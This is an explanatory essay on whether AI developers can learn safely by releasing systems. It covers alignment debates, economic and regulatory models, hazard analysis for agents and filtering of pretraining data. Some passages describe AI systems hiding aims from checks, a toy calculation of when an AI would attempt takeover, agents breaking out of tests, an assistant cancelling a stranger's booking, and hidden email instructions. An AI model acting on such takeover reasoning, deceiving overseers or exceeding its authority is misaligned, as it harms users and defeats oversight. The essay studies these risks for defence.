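Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that ordinary product repair will align AI, a 60 percent chance that no amount of repair will, and a 10 percent chance that repair will work only with extra research. Successful research on repair then raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that research on methods that don't rely on repair has a one in 20 chance of succeeding in the 60 percent case, which adds three points. On these numbers, a researcher should work on repair, even though most of the danger lies in the case that repair can't fix. If the chance that extra research on repair would make the difference is only 1 percent, the researcher should work on the other methods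 instead.

Wentworth argues that the middle case is tiny. Companies already fix what their customers complain about, without help from alignment researchers, so he thinks it would be a strange accident if a few extra rounds of trial and error made the difference between survival and extinction. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but it is an estimate, and the original argument doesn't support it. Researchers can also deliberately create a dangerous fault in a small model and practise finding it, a kind of trial and error that ordinary commerce supplies much less of.

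### The first critical try

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He meant the first time they operate an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if they had aligned it badly. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

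Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims: that a failure on the critical try would be fatal, and that nobody could learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim but expected people to learn a lot before the critical try. Researchers could already practise by studying small-scale models of alignment failures and by trying to meet standards for understanding an AI's inner workings that were still beyond them.

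A task that allows no second try can still allow practice beforehand, which makes a fatal mistake less likely. A bomb disposal officer who cuts the wrong wire on a live bomb doesn't get to try again, but has spent years practising on dummies. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from similar tasks with lower stakes. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

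Christiano also conceded that having a single try made the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not so much harder for scientists. He expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until too late. He thought people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, and he would have preferred to start with a plan that looked workable on paper. These are reasons for a developer to state its safety case before release, even if the evidence for it comes from experiments.

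Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). He questions whether people can learn enough from earlier tests, and denies ever having said that they can learn nothing from them.

NASA's Mars Observer is one of his examples. Its engineers understood the physics and had learned from earlier probes. They lost contact with the probe after 11 months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce 11 months without gravity.

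NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio so that engineers could make repairs. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction. An AI developer who relies on rollback has the same weakness, because even a minor fault is permanent if it disables the means of repair.

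These cases show that a project can fail even after the people running it have learned a lot, but not how often that happens. Viking 1 landed safely on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars and had worked for six years before the update. Several people who replied to Yudkowsky similarly complained that he had shown alignment could be extremely hard, but not how much of what people learn from weaker AI carries over to stronger AI. The two sides mainly disagree about how much carries over, which analogies with spacecraft can't measure.

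### An attempt to imagine success

Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, tried to estimate it for one imagined project. Harms agrees with Wentworth that the project would be reckless and probably fail. He doubts only that anyone can know this in advance.

His imagined AI, Yunna, is about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown and reporting its own faults. They can read its reasoning, inspect its network, set traps for it, and control how many copies run. But their training examples contain mistakes, so Yunna has learned a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility. The developers now have to fix this error without losing control.

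Going through Wentworth's list, Harms thought that watchful developers could notice a jump in ability and shut Yunna down, unless the jump was very large. Yunna would also help them search for deception, because reporting it was among the things they rewarded. He worried most that nobody has an exact definition of corrigibility, so the developers might train towards a mistaken one, and Yunna might sincerely persuade them that it was correct.

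Harms put the chance of doom at 25 percent from sudden gains, 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from confusion about the goal. The chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. This assumes the dangers are independent. If they tended to occur together, the chance could be as high as 30 percent, and if they rarely overlapped, it could be zero. Harms described the calculation as thinking out loud, and it is useful mainly for showing how several moderate dangers combine into a large one.

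In the discussion under Harms's essay, Wentworth answered that training wouldn't produce even a roughly corrigible Yunna, because developers would reward text that sounds as if the model had searched its own mind for faults, and the model can write such text without searching. Harms compared Yunna to a student who passes harder and harder algebra tests, until a teacher may reasonably conclude that the student knows algebra. Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy instead of something hard have usually misunderstood how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement.

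This is too strong as a general rule. Doctors used a blood test to help diagnose the man who ate bromide, without observing what the bromide did in his brain. They could trust the test because earlier doctors had compared such readings with what happened to patients. Nobody has a comparable record for the motives of an AI system, so Wentworth's objection is a serious one there. Researchers can build part of such a record by training a hidden aim into a model and asking colleagues to find it, but a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

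### What has to carry over to stronger systems

OpenAI's argument for learning by release relies on gradual progress. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended that premise in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Barak estimates that the length of task AI can complete roughly quadruples each year, so AI would match a top hacker first, then a team of them, then a powerful state. If models were developing a tendency to act covertly, he would expect people to see failures of growing size. For no such failures to appear, every generation would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If people did lose control, he thought, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

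The discussion under Barak's post includes the answer from the book's online supplement. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out, so you haven't learned what he will do with an army. Similarly, developers can safely test only an AI that has no realistic chance of taking over, but they need to know how it will behave once it has that chance.

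Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty, because an AI system's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability grows gradually. Suppose that a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at −4, and behaving well at 0. If p is its chance of success, the expected value of an attempt is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80 percent. The system therefore behaves well while p climbs from 1 to 79 percent, and attempts a takeover once p passes 80 percent.

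The calculation assumes that a system knows its chances and loses little by waiting. One participant in the discussion noted that an AI might attempt a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success if it expected more powerful successors to replace it. Weak systems may also misjudge their chances. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that models can do alarming things long before they could take over anything, which fits Barak's expectation better than the idea that they would always wait. But people can't tell from the incidents they notice whether some other model is waiting.

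Learning from failures also requires people to respond to them. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. The harm may therefore stay small until very late, while people get used to AIs making slightly better attempts to escape. Barak, too, accepts that people might explain the failures away.

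The speed of progress matters as much as its smoothness. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940, when troops came through the Ardennes forest one unit after another. France could see them coming, but it couldn't extend within days a line of fortifications it had been building since 1929. At the rate Barak cites, the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months. If a developer takes a year to trace and repair a deep fault in a model, the newest models by then will be able to do tasks four times as long as that model could. More time could make a large difference. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay that argues superintelligence is likely to cause extinction, one critic guessed that having three years to work on near-human AI would make a takeover look three times less likely.

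Barak's argument holds only if dangerous faults show up in weaker models, repairs keep working in stronger ones, and the developer's checks stay reliable once a model has more to gain by fooling them. The trend in task length is evidence about ability, but it is not direct evidence for any of these conditions. There is some evidence that repairs may not carry over. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that models often look good after light training towards a target, then get worse under heavier training as they learn to exploit flaws in how developers measure success. Barak replied that developers would be able to see such a decline. They could for many faults, but they cannot rehearse the case in which a model could really take over.

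### Release as an unstated reward

Releasing a model lets developers observe it, but it can also change the next model, because people post the first model's output online and developers later train on text from the web. GPT-3.5, for example, learned partly from web text collected after the release of GPT-3. People are more likely to share answers that worked, so they unintentionally select part of the next model's training data.

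Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They gave it 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), planning the work of Mars rovers (Rovers), and pushing boxes through a maze (Sokoban). A program checked each answer and discarded the failures. If several answers solved the same puzzle, the researchers kept the one with the fewest steps. They trained the next generation on the remaining answers, including the model's written reasoning, and repeated this five times. The table gives the average number of puzzles solved over three runs.

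| Puzzle | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 |

Most of the gain came from training only on correct answers. When Corrêa and colleagues trained on all the Blocksworld answers, right and wrong, the fifth generation solved only 79.3 puzzles, although it had learned from 4,017 answers instead of 356. The researchers tested each generation on the same puzzles they had used for training, so memorization may explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because later generations also found longer solutions. The original model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

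Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let R be 1 if somebody keeps the answer and 0 otherwise. For N answers, a standard reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE moves the model's weights in the direction

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

where ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the direction that raises the probability of answer i fastest. Discarded answers have R = 0 and drop out of the sum. If N₊ answers remain, the expression equals N₊/N multiplied by

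(1/N₊) Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ), summed over the kept answers

which is the direction in which ordinary training on the kept answers moves the weights. The two methods differ only in the size of the step. Answers from earlier generations get different weights in the sum, but they also act as rewarded examples.

People who select which answers to share are therefore setting a reward, even if they only want to share something useful. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward may work against safety training. For example, people might post a chatbot's confident advice about diets but rarely post its replies telling them to see a doctor. Even if a developer trained the current model to reply cautiously, the shared text would push the next model towards confidence. Like Wentworth's raters, the people selecting answers can reward only what looks good to them.

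The experiment doesn't show that this happens in practice. A program judged the answers by a fixed and correct standard, whereas real users disagree and make mistakes. The researchers didn't measure whether the repeated training weakened any safeguards. Developers also filter web text and do safety training afterwards, which may outweigh the effect. People post a chatbot's embarrassing failures as well as its successes. Nobody knows whether text from earlier models makes a given model more or less safe. A developer could find out by training two copies, one with that text and one without, and comparing how often each gives dangerous advice.

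## Economic models of releasing to learn and waiting to learn

Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Barak disagree about how much people can learn about a dangerous system before making an irreversible mistake. Economists have modeled this problem as a choice among releasing a technology, releasing a little of it, and waiting. Their models show which facts about learning and harm should decide the choice, but not how dangerous AI is.

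### The value of keeping an option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural resource when the development can't be reversed. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more later will be too quick to develop it.

Suppose releasing an AI system to everyone earns 10 in each of two periods. The system has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it causes irreversible damage of 200. Releasing it immediately earns 20 and causes expected damage of 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the expected value of immediate release is 0.

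The developer could instead wait for one period while researchers study the system. If they find out for certain whether it is harmful, the developer releases it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they learn nothing, releasing the system carries the same risk with only one period of earnings left, and is worth 10 − 20 = −10. The developer would then do better never to release it, so waiting is worth 0.

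Or the developer could release the system to a tenth of the users. In the first period this earns 1 and does expected damage of 2. If it reveals whether the system is safe, the developer can go on to full release if it is and stop if it isn't, which adds 9. The plan is worth 1 − 2 + 9 = 8, nearly as much as waiting for research that succeeds. But harm doesn't always shrink with the number of users. If the danger is that somebody will use the system to make a pathogen, one user may be enough. The small release then does expected damage of 20 and is worth 1 − 20 + 9 = −10.

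Quasi-option value is economists' term for the gain from being able to learn before committing. In the example it is 9, the difference between waiting with good research and waiting with useless research. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that this value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If full release earned 20 a period, releasing at once would be worth 40 − 20 = 20, and waiting for perfect information only 0.9 × 20 = 18. The developer should then release at once despite the risk of permanent harm, because waiting for the information would lose too much in earnings.

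Fisher and Hanemann also distinguished learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies under the seabed, but biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without anyone clearing the land it grows on. If people can learn only by developing, that strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how quickly a small trial yields information. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning without development was often the more realistic case for environmental harm.

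Companies that buy AI face a milder version of the choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that a small pilot beats both waiting and full deployment if the company learns enough from it at a limited cost. Deploying at once is better if the company builds its system from parts it can easily replace, which fits Collingridge's advice to keep technology flexible.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning as time passes

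*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns by waiting. In its model, every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning. The more capable the technology is, the more damage a disaster does.

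Let μ be the probability that there will be a disaster, given that none has happened yet. It falls as time passes quietly:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05 a year, so the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

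If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of a disaster, η is the chance that the sector is then stuck, and the bracket is the loss from being stuck. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output and also suffers damage of δQₙ, which exceeds the new technology's own output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate (gₒ or gₙ) adds up these losses over all future years.

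Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent and growth under the old technology at 2 percent. They assume that half of the sectors using the new technology cannot stop using it after a disaster, and that the damage ranges from one to five times output. Under these assumptions, a faster-growing technology should start to spread sooner but take longer to reach every sector. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the first sector should switch after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the first should switch after about nine years and the last after almost 60.

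Damage grows along with capability, so a sector that cannot abandon a fast-growing technology suffers more each year. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters would take a risk for almost no gain. A technology that was already much better would spread sooner. The result about growth holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

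Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage it ignores, but a single rate for all sectors wouldn't change who adopts first. A social media company that profits from disinformation would still adopt before a firm that would bear its own losses. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a rule that keeps the most dangerous sectors out until the technology has a longer record and lets the others choose freely.

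All this depends on the equation for μ, in which people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this for simplicity, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But it means that people never learn from using the technology, so the model leaves out the main argument for iterative deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and leave this for later work.

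### Gans: learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. In the first, society adopts AI at a level x, from 0 (no adoption) to 1 (full adoption). Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d. The chance that society notices the harm in the first period is x, so wider adoption makes detection more likely.

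If nobody notices any harm, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

A trial that reveals no harm reduces a 10 percent probability of harm to 5.3 percent if it covers half the population, but only to 9.1 percent if it covers a tenth.

Suppose first that society can withdraw AI after one period, and ignore discounting. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second it is worth (1 − μ)b, because society keeps AI only if it is safe. Let b be 10, d be 120 and μ be 10 percent. Society then expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 9 in the second, so it should adopt AI even though the first period looks like a bad bet. Without any learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below 8.3 percent. With learning, the limit rises to 15.4 percent. (A sign error in the January 2024 version of the paper would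 put it at 18.2 percent.)

If society can't withdraw AI, a larger trial reveals more but also commits more people to a technology that may be harmful. The extra value from learning is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the population taking part, so it is greatest when half take part. The earlier example fits this version of the model if the damage of 200 is spread evenly over the two periods. Full adoption and no adoption are then both worth 0, and the best plan is to release the system to half the population, which is worth 2.25. Releasing it to a tenth is worth 0.81, compared with 8 in the earlier example, because a release of that size now has a one in ten chance of exposing a harmful system, whereas before it was certain to show whether the system was harmful.

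The table shows how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period, compared with adoption in a society that expects to learn nothing.

| How society learns | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More adoption | Less if adoption already looks worthwhile; more if it looks somewhat too risky |
| As time passes | No change | Less if adoption already looks worthwhile; otherwise no change |

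Gans therefore differs from Acemoglu and Lensman mainly in where he assumes the information comes from. If he assumes that society learns as time passes, his reason for speeding up disappears. Irreversible harm is a reason for caution in both models, but it doesn't rule out a trial when a trial is the only way to learn.

Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. OpenAI discovered the medical spam written with GPT-3 because customers were using the model. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found the asthma errors in ChatGPT Health using written scenarios rather than patients, so OpenAI could have run the same test before launch. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when a system behaves the same in the laboratory as in the world. He expects them to miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, as students might when a chatbot can do their homework.

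Gans's practical advice is also more cautious than "adopt faster". In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an opinion piece from June 2024, he recommended more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This is good advice if small experiments reveal a lot, but in his own model they reveal little, so a developer who follows it has to choose trials that are unusually likely to reveal the harm.

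### Regulators who know less than the developer

In the models so far, one planner makes every decision. A real regulator has to deal with developers who know more than it does and may be more optimistic. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a regulator who charges a developer for all the harm its system does to the public. This works if they agree about the risk. But if the regulator expects damage of 100 and the developer expects 10, the developer expects a bill of 10 and releases too readily. The regulator could adjust the charge if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would have a reason to lie.

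Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either approve the release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. They cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company choosing such a trial itself. Their scheme requires that the trial be informative and that the regulator be able to reverse the release, but the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs.

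In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a regulator with a harder problem. A developer advances a technology in irreversible steps, through more research or wider deployment, and privately learns about its dangers along the way. Given the same evidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how fast, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result.

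Their solution is a fixed tax on starting risky research, combined with a hard limit on how far the developer may go. The tax doesn't rise with each step, so it doesn't affect the decision to continue. If bad news makes the developer stop early, the regulator would want it to stop too. The developer has to stop at the limit, however confident it has become.

Suppose that each step gains the developer and society 1 each if the technology is good, and costs them 1 each if it is bad. If it is bad, society also loses a tenth of the square of the number of steps. Both sides start out 80 percent sure that the technology is good. After l steps, the developer expects to have gained 0.8l − 0.2l = 0.6l, and society 0.6l − 0.02l². Koh and Sanguanmoo set the limit where the sum of the two is largest:

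1.2l − 0.02l²

This is at 30 steps. The tax equals what the developer expects to gain by then, 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Without a limit, a developer whose confidence falls to 51 percent after bad news would continue, because each further step still gains it 0.02 on average. At that level of confidence, society can expect to lose 4.7 after 10 steps and 488 after 100. A tax of 0.1 on every step would only raise the confidence the developer needs to continue from 50 to 55 percent, and society's possible losses would still be unlimited. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this problem weak optimism. It is especially likely when harm is rare and extreme, because each step without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident.

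The limit also stops a developer who has discovered that its technology is safe, because the regulator can't tell this developer apart from one who only hopes so. If the regulator learns as well, it can move the limit, but it should do so only in response to its own evidence, not because the developer says it has become more confident. A regulator with its own experts can therefore allow good technology to go further.

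The regulator allows 30 steps because it counts the tax revenue as a gain to society, which is open to objection. Without that revenue, society's expected payoff is greatest at 15 steps. Counting it makes sense when money can compensate for the harm, but not when the harm is a catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator can give revenue less weight, which in this example would move the limit back towards 15.

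### A limit on speed

A fixed limit controls how far a developer goes, but not how quickly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time to the problem, so that people learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Some facts can be learned only by doing both. For example, a short study of many people might have missed the harm from leaded petrol, and so might a long study of a few.

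The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. In the two-period example, it would allow no release in the first period if research alone would reveal the truth. If only use would reveal the truth, it would allow a release to a tenth of the users, provided the harm shrank as well. This plan sets the maximum pace for the developer, who may go slower without penalty. The regulator revises the plan as it learns. There is no tax, since the regulator in this version cares only about the technology's effects.

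Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no other rule has a better worst case. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than carry out its own plan. If the developer knows more and chooses to go slower, it gives up gains it values highly to avoid harm it largely ignores. Society values those gains relatively less and minds the harm more, so it also benefits from the delay. The proof covers any developer whose preferences differ from society's in this way.

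They also proved that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to rewrite later. If the regulator had promised a developer a subsidy for moving up to the limit, it would want to cancel the subsidy once the work was under way, because the developer would be more willing to stop without it. A developer who expected this could change its behaviour to influence the new rules. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.

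A regulator can therefore set a good limit without knowing what the developer knows or how much the developer cares about harm. But the regulator must still decide how fast it would go in the developer's place, which requires estimating the danger and how quickly people will learn about it. If those estimates are badly wrong, the limit will be in the wrong place and the guarantee won't help much.

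Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A regulator who shared that view would have set a generous limit just before the public learned of that summer's break-ins by AI agents. In an extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a dangerous technology may become safe while people develop defences, which gives the regulator a reason to go slowly besides learning.

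### Rivals, unnoticed failures and harm before release

In the two-period example, waiting is worth 9 because the earnings are still available in the second period. If a rival took half of them in the meantime, waiting would be worth 4.5. If the rival released an equally dangerous system, waiting wouldn't prevent the damage. None of the models above includes such a rival.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance, while safety improves at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader has reason to slow down even without a regulator. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Because the firms care only about their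 own profits, they may race even when the danger to everybody else is far too high. Holding back is harder to sustain when a firm can build a lead in secret and reveal it only at deployment.

Most of these models also treat the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety, and assume that the planner knows how strong that evidence is. In the earlier example, the release to a tenth of the users was worth 8 when it was certain to expose a harmful system. If it has only an even chance of doing so, there is a 5 percent chance that the system is harmful but appears safe, and that the developer releases it to everyone. The full release then earns 10 and does the remaining 180 of damage, which reduces the value of the plan by 0.05 × 170 = 8.5, to −0.5. The developer would do better never to release the system. The value of a small release therefore depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows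 for most harms from chatbots.

The example also assumes that an unreleased system does no harm, but the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 did so before any public release. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of training a more capable model from the danger that builds up every month a model is in use, including inside the company. Slower development prolongs the danger from use without reducing the danger from training, so it helps only if people learn enough about safety in the extra time. In the two-period example, if studying the system in the laboratory carried a 5 percent chance of doing 200 of damage, the expected damage would be 10, more than the 9 that waiting is worth.

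*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, includes this danger in its comparison of early and later pauses for safety research. An early pause protects more of the development that follows. A later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would lose much of their value before developers needed them. Even then, these advantages must outweigh the danger the developer runs before and during the later pause.

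A limit on public release alone wouldn't address the danger from training. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could, because it can apply to development as well as deployment. Proposals for a waiting period between models would also apply to both. But to limit development, the regulator would have to know what the developer was building before the public saw it.

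## Building safety into AI systems from the start

In most of the economic models, people can wait or find out how dangerous a technology is, but they can't make it safer, although engineers often can. In their September 2026 essay, subtitled *Not Optional, Not Later*, Lu and Bengio argue that developers should build safety into AI agents before putting them to work, because an agent chooses its own route to a goal and may do things that nobody foresaw or authorised.

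In one of Lu and Bengio's examples, an AI personal assistant moved its user up the waitlist for a gym class by cancelling another customer's place, which it then couldn't restore. The model treated a stranger's booking as an obstacle, and the booking service didn't check who was cancelling. If only one of these problems were fixed, either the service would still be open to other agents or the model would still look for another way round. Lu and Bengio therefore want safeguards both in the model and in the software around it.

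In one design for AI agents, software called the scaffold plans and proposes actions, while a separate part, the harness, controls the agent's information, tools, permissions and network connections. Before any action with serious consequences, separate checks estimate the action's effects, whether the agent has authority to take it, and whether the target is the right one. The harness can then allow the action, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person, or fall back on something safe. A separate monitor receives a copy of everything through a one-way channel, so the agent can't tamper with the monitor's records.

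A developer would struggle to add much of this later. If an agent already holds its user's passwords and deals with websites directly, a harness has nowhere to intervene to stop it. A developer also can't remove a document from the training data of a finished model.

Others have adopted Leveson's view that safety is a property of a whole system. After a workshop on her methods at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote, "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." Lu and Bengio describe their architecture but do not test it, so evidence for it has to come from work on its parts.

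### From losses to constraints

Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), is a way to identify, before anything goes wrong, the constraints a system needs. Suppose a medical practice wants an AI agent to read patients' emails and book, move and cancel their appointments.

The analysts start with the losses the practice wants to avoid, such as a patient coming to harm for lack of care, or a stranger learning about a patient's illness. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. It is a hazard if a patient needs a doctor today and has no appointment, even if she happens to recover. Each hazard implies a constraint, such as that a patient who reports urgent symptoms must hear from a nurse within 30 minutes. The analysts can complete these steps without knowing how a language model works.

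Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. Patients send requests to the agent, the agent sends commands to the booking system, and a receptionist can overrule the agent. For every command, the analysts ask what happens if the agent fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long. The table applies these questions to cancelling an appointment.

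| How the command goes wrong | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A patient has recovered and cancels, but the agent leaves the slot filled and a sick patient can't have it | The agent must act on every request to cancel, or pass it on, within an hour |
| Given wrongly | The agent cancels one patient's visit to make room for another | The booking system must get confirmation from the patient who holds the appointment |
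| Wrong moment | The agent cancels the old appointment before securing a new one | The booking system must keep the old slot until it has confirmed the new one |
| Too long | A doctor is away for a morning, and the agent clears the whole week | The receptionist must approve more than five cancellations in a row |

Finally, the analysts ask why the agent might break each constraint. It might confuse two patients with the same name, work from an outdated calendar, or obey an instruction that a stranger hid in an email. The receptionist might approve requests without reading them, because nearly all of them are fine. Engineers use the answers to decide where to put each safeguard. For example, the booking system should check that the patient was asked before a cancellation, because it doesn't read emails. Instructing the agent to ask isn't enough, since somebody may mislead it.

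The table still contains only what the analysts thought of. Singhal (2026) adds in *The Conscience Fallacy* that every safeguard makes a system more complicated and can create new ways for accidents to happen.

People who use the method can answer that they don't have to foresee every cause. If the booking system requires the patient's confirmation, it will block a wrongful cancellation whether the agent misread a name, obeyed a hostile email or deferred too readily to someone else. There are far fewer losses than ways to cause them, so a list of losses is more likely to be complete than a list of causes.

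That answer fails when the analysts leave a loss off their list. They might never imagine a patient asking the booking agent whether she can stop taking her tablets. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults help because engineers can list what the agent may do and make it refuse everything else. This is practical for an agent with a dozen functions, but much harder for a general assistant, which people buy because nobody has to list its uses in advance.

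Singhal also asks who decides what counts as a loss. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is unacceptable under society's current values. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds and then check whether their models stay within them. Singhal calls this security rather than safety. The practice would face the same problem, since patients and the manager might rank the losses differently. A hazard analysis would make their disagreement more specific but wouldn't resolve it.

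### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some constraints concern what a model knows. A developer who doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons usually trains it to refuse such requests after it has already learned the biology. The knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can usually undo the refusals with a little more training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the dangerous material before pre-training. Their filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small model trained on examples labelled by experts then judged the rest. This second stage needed less than one percent of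 the computing used to train the main model. The strictest version skipped this stage and dropped every document the first had flagged, about 8 percent of the total.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and compared what the models knew about topics related to biological threats. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because a model that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge hardly declined.

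The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pre-training had lasted. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly broke the added safeguards, but it made no difference to the filtered models. This durability is useful to developers who publish their models' weights, because every copy includes the safeguard.

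Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous facts supplied to it, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking, which disrupts how the model processes such text, reduced this problem. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the facts. The researchers point out that someone who can find the text with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing facts.

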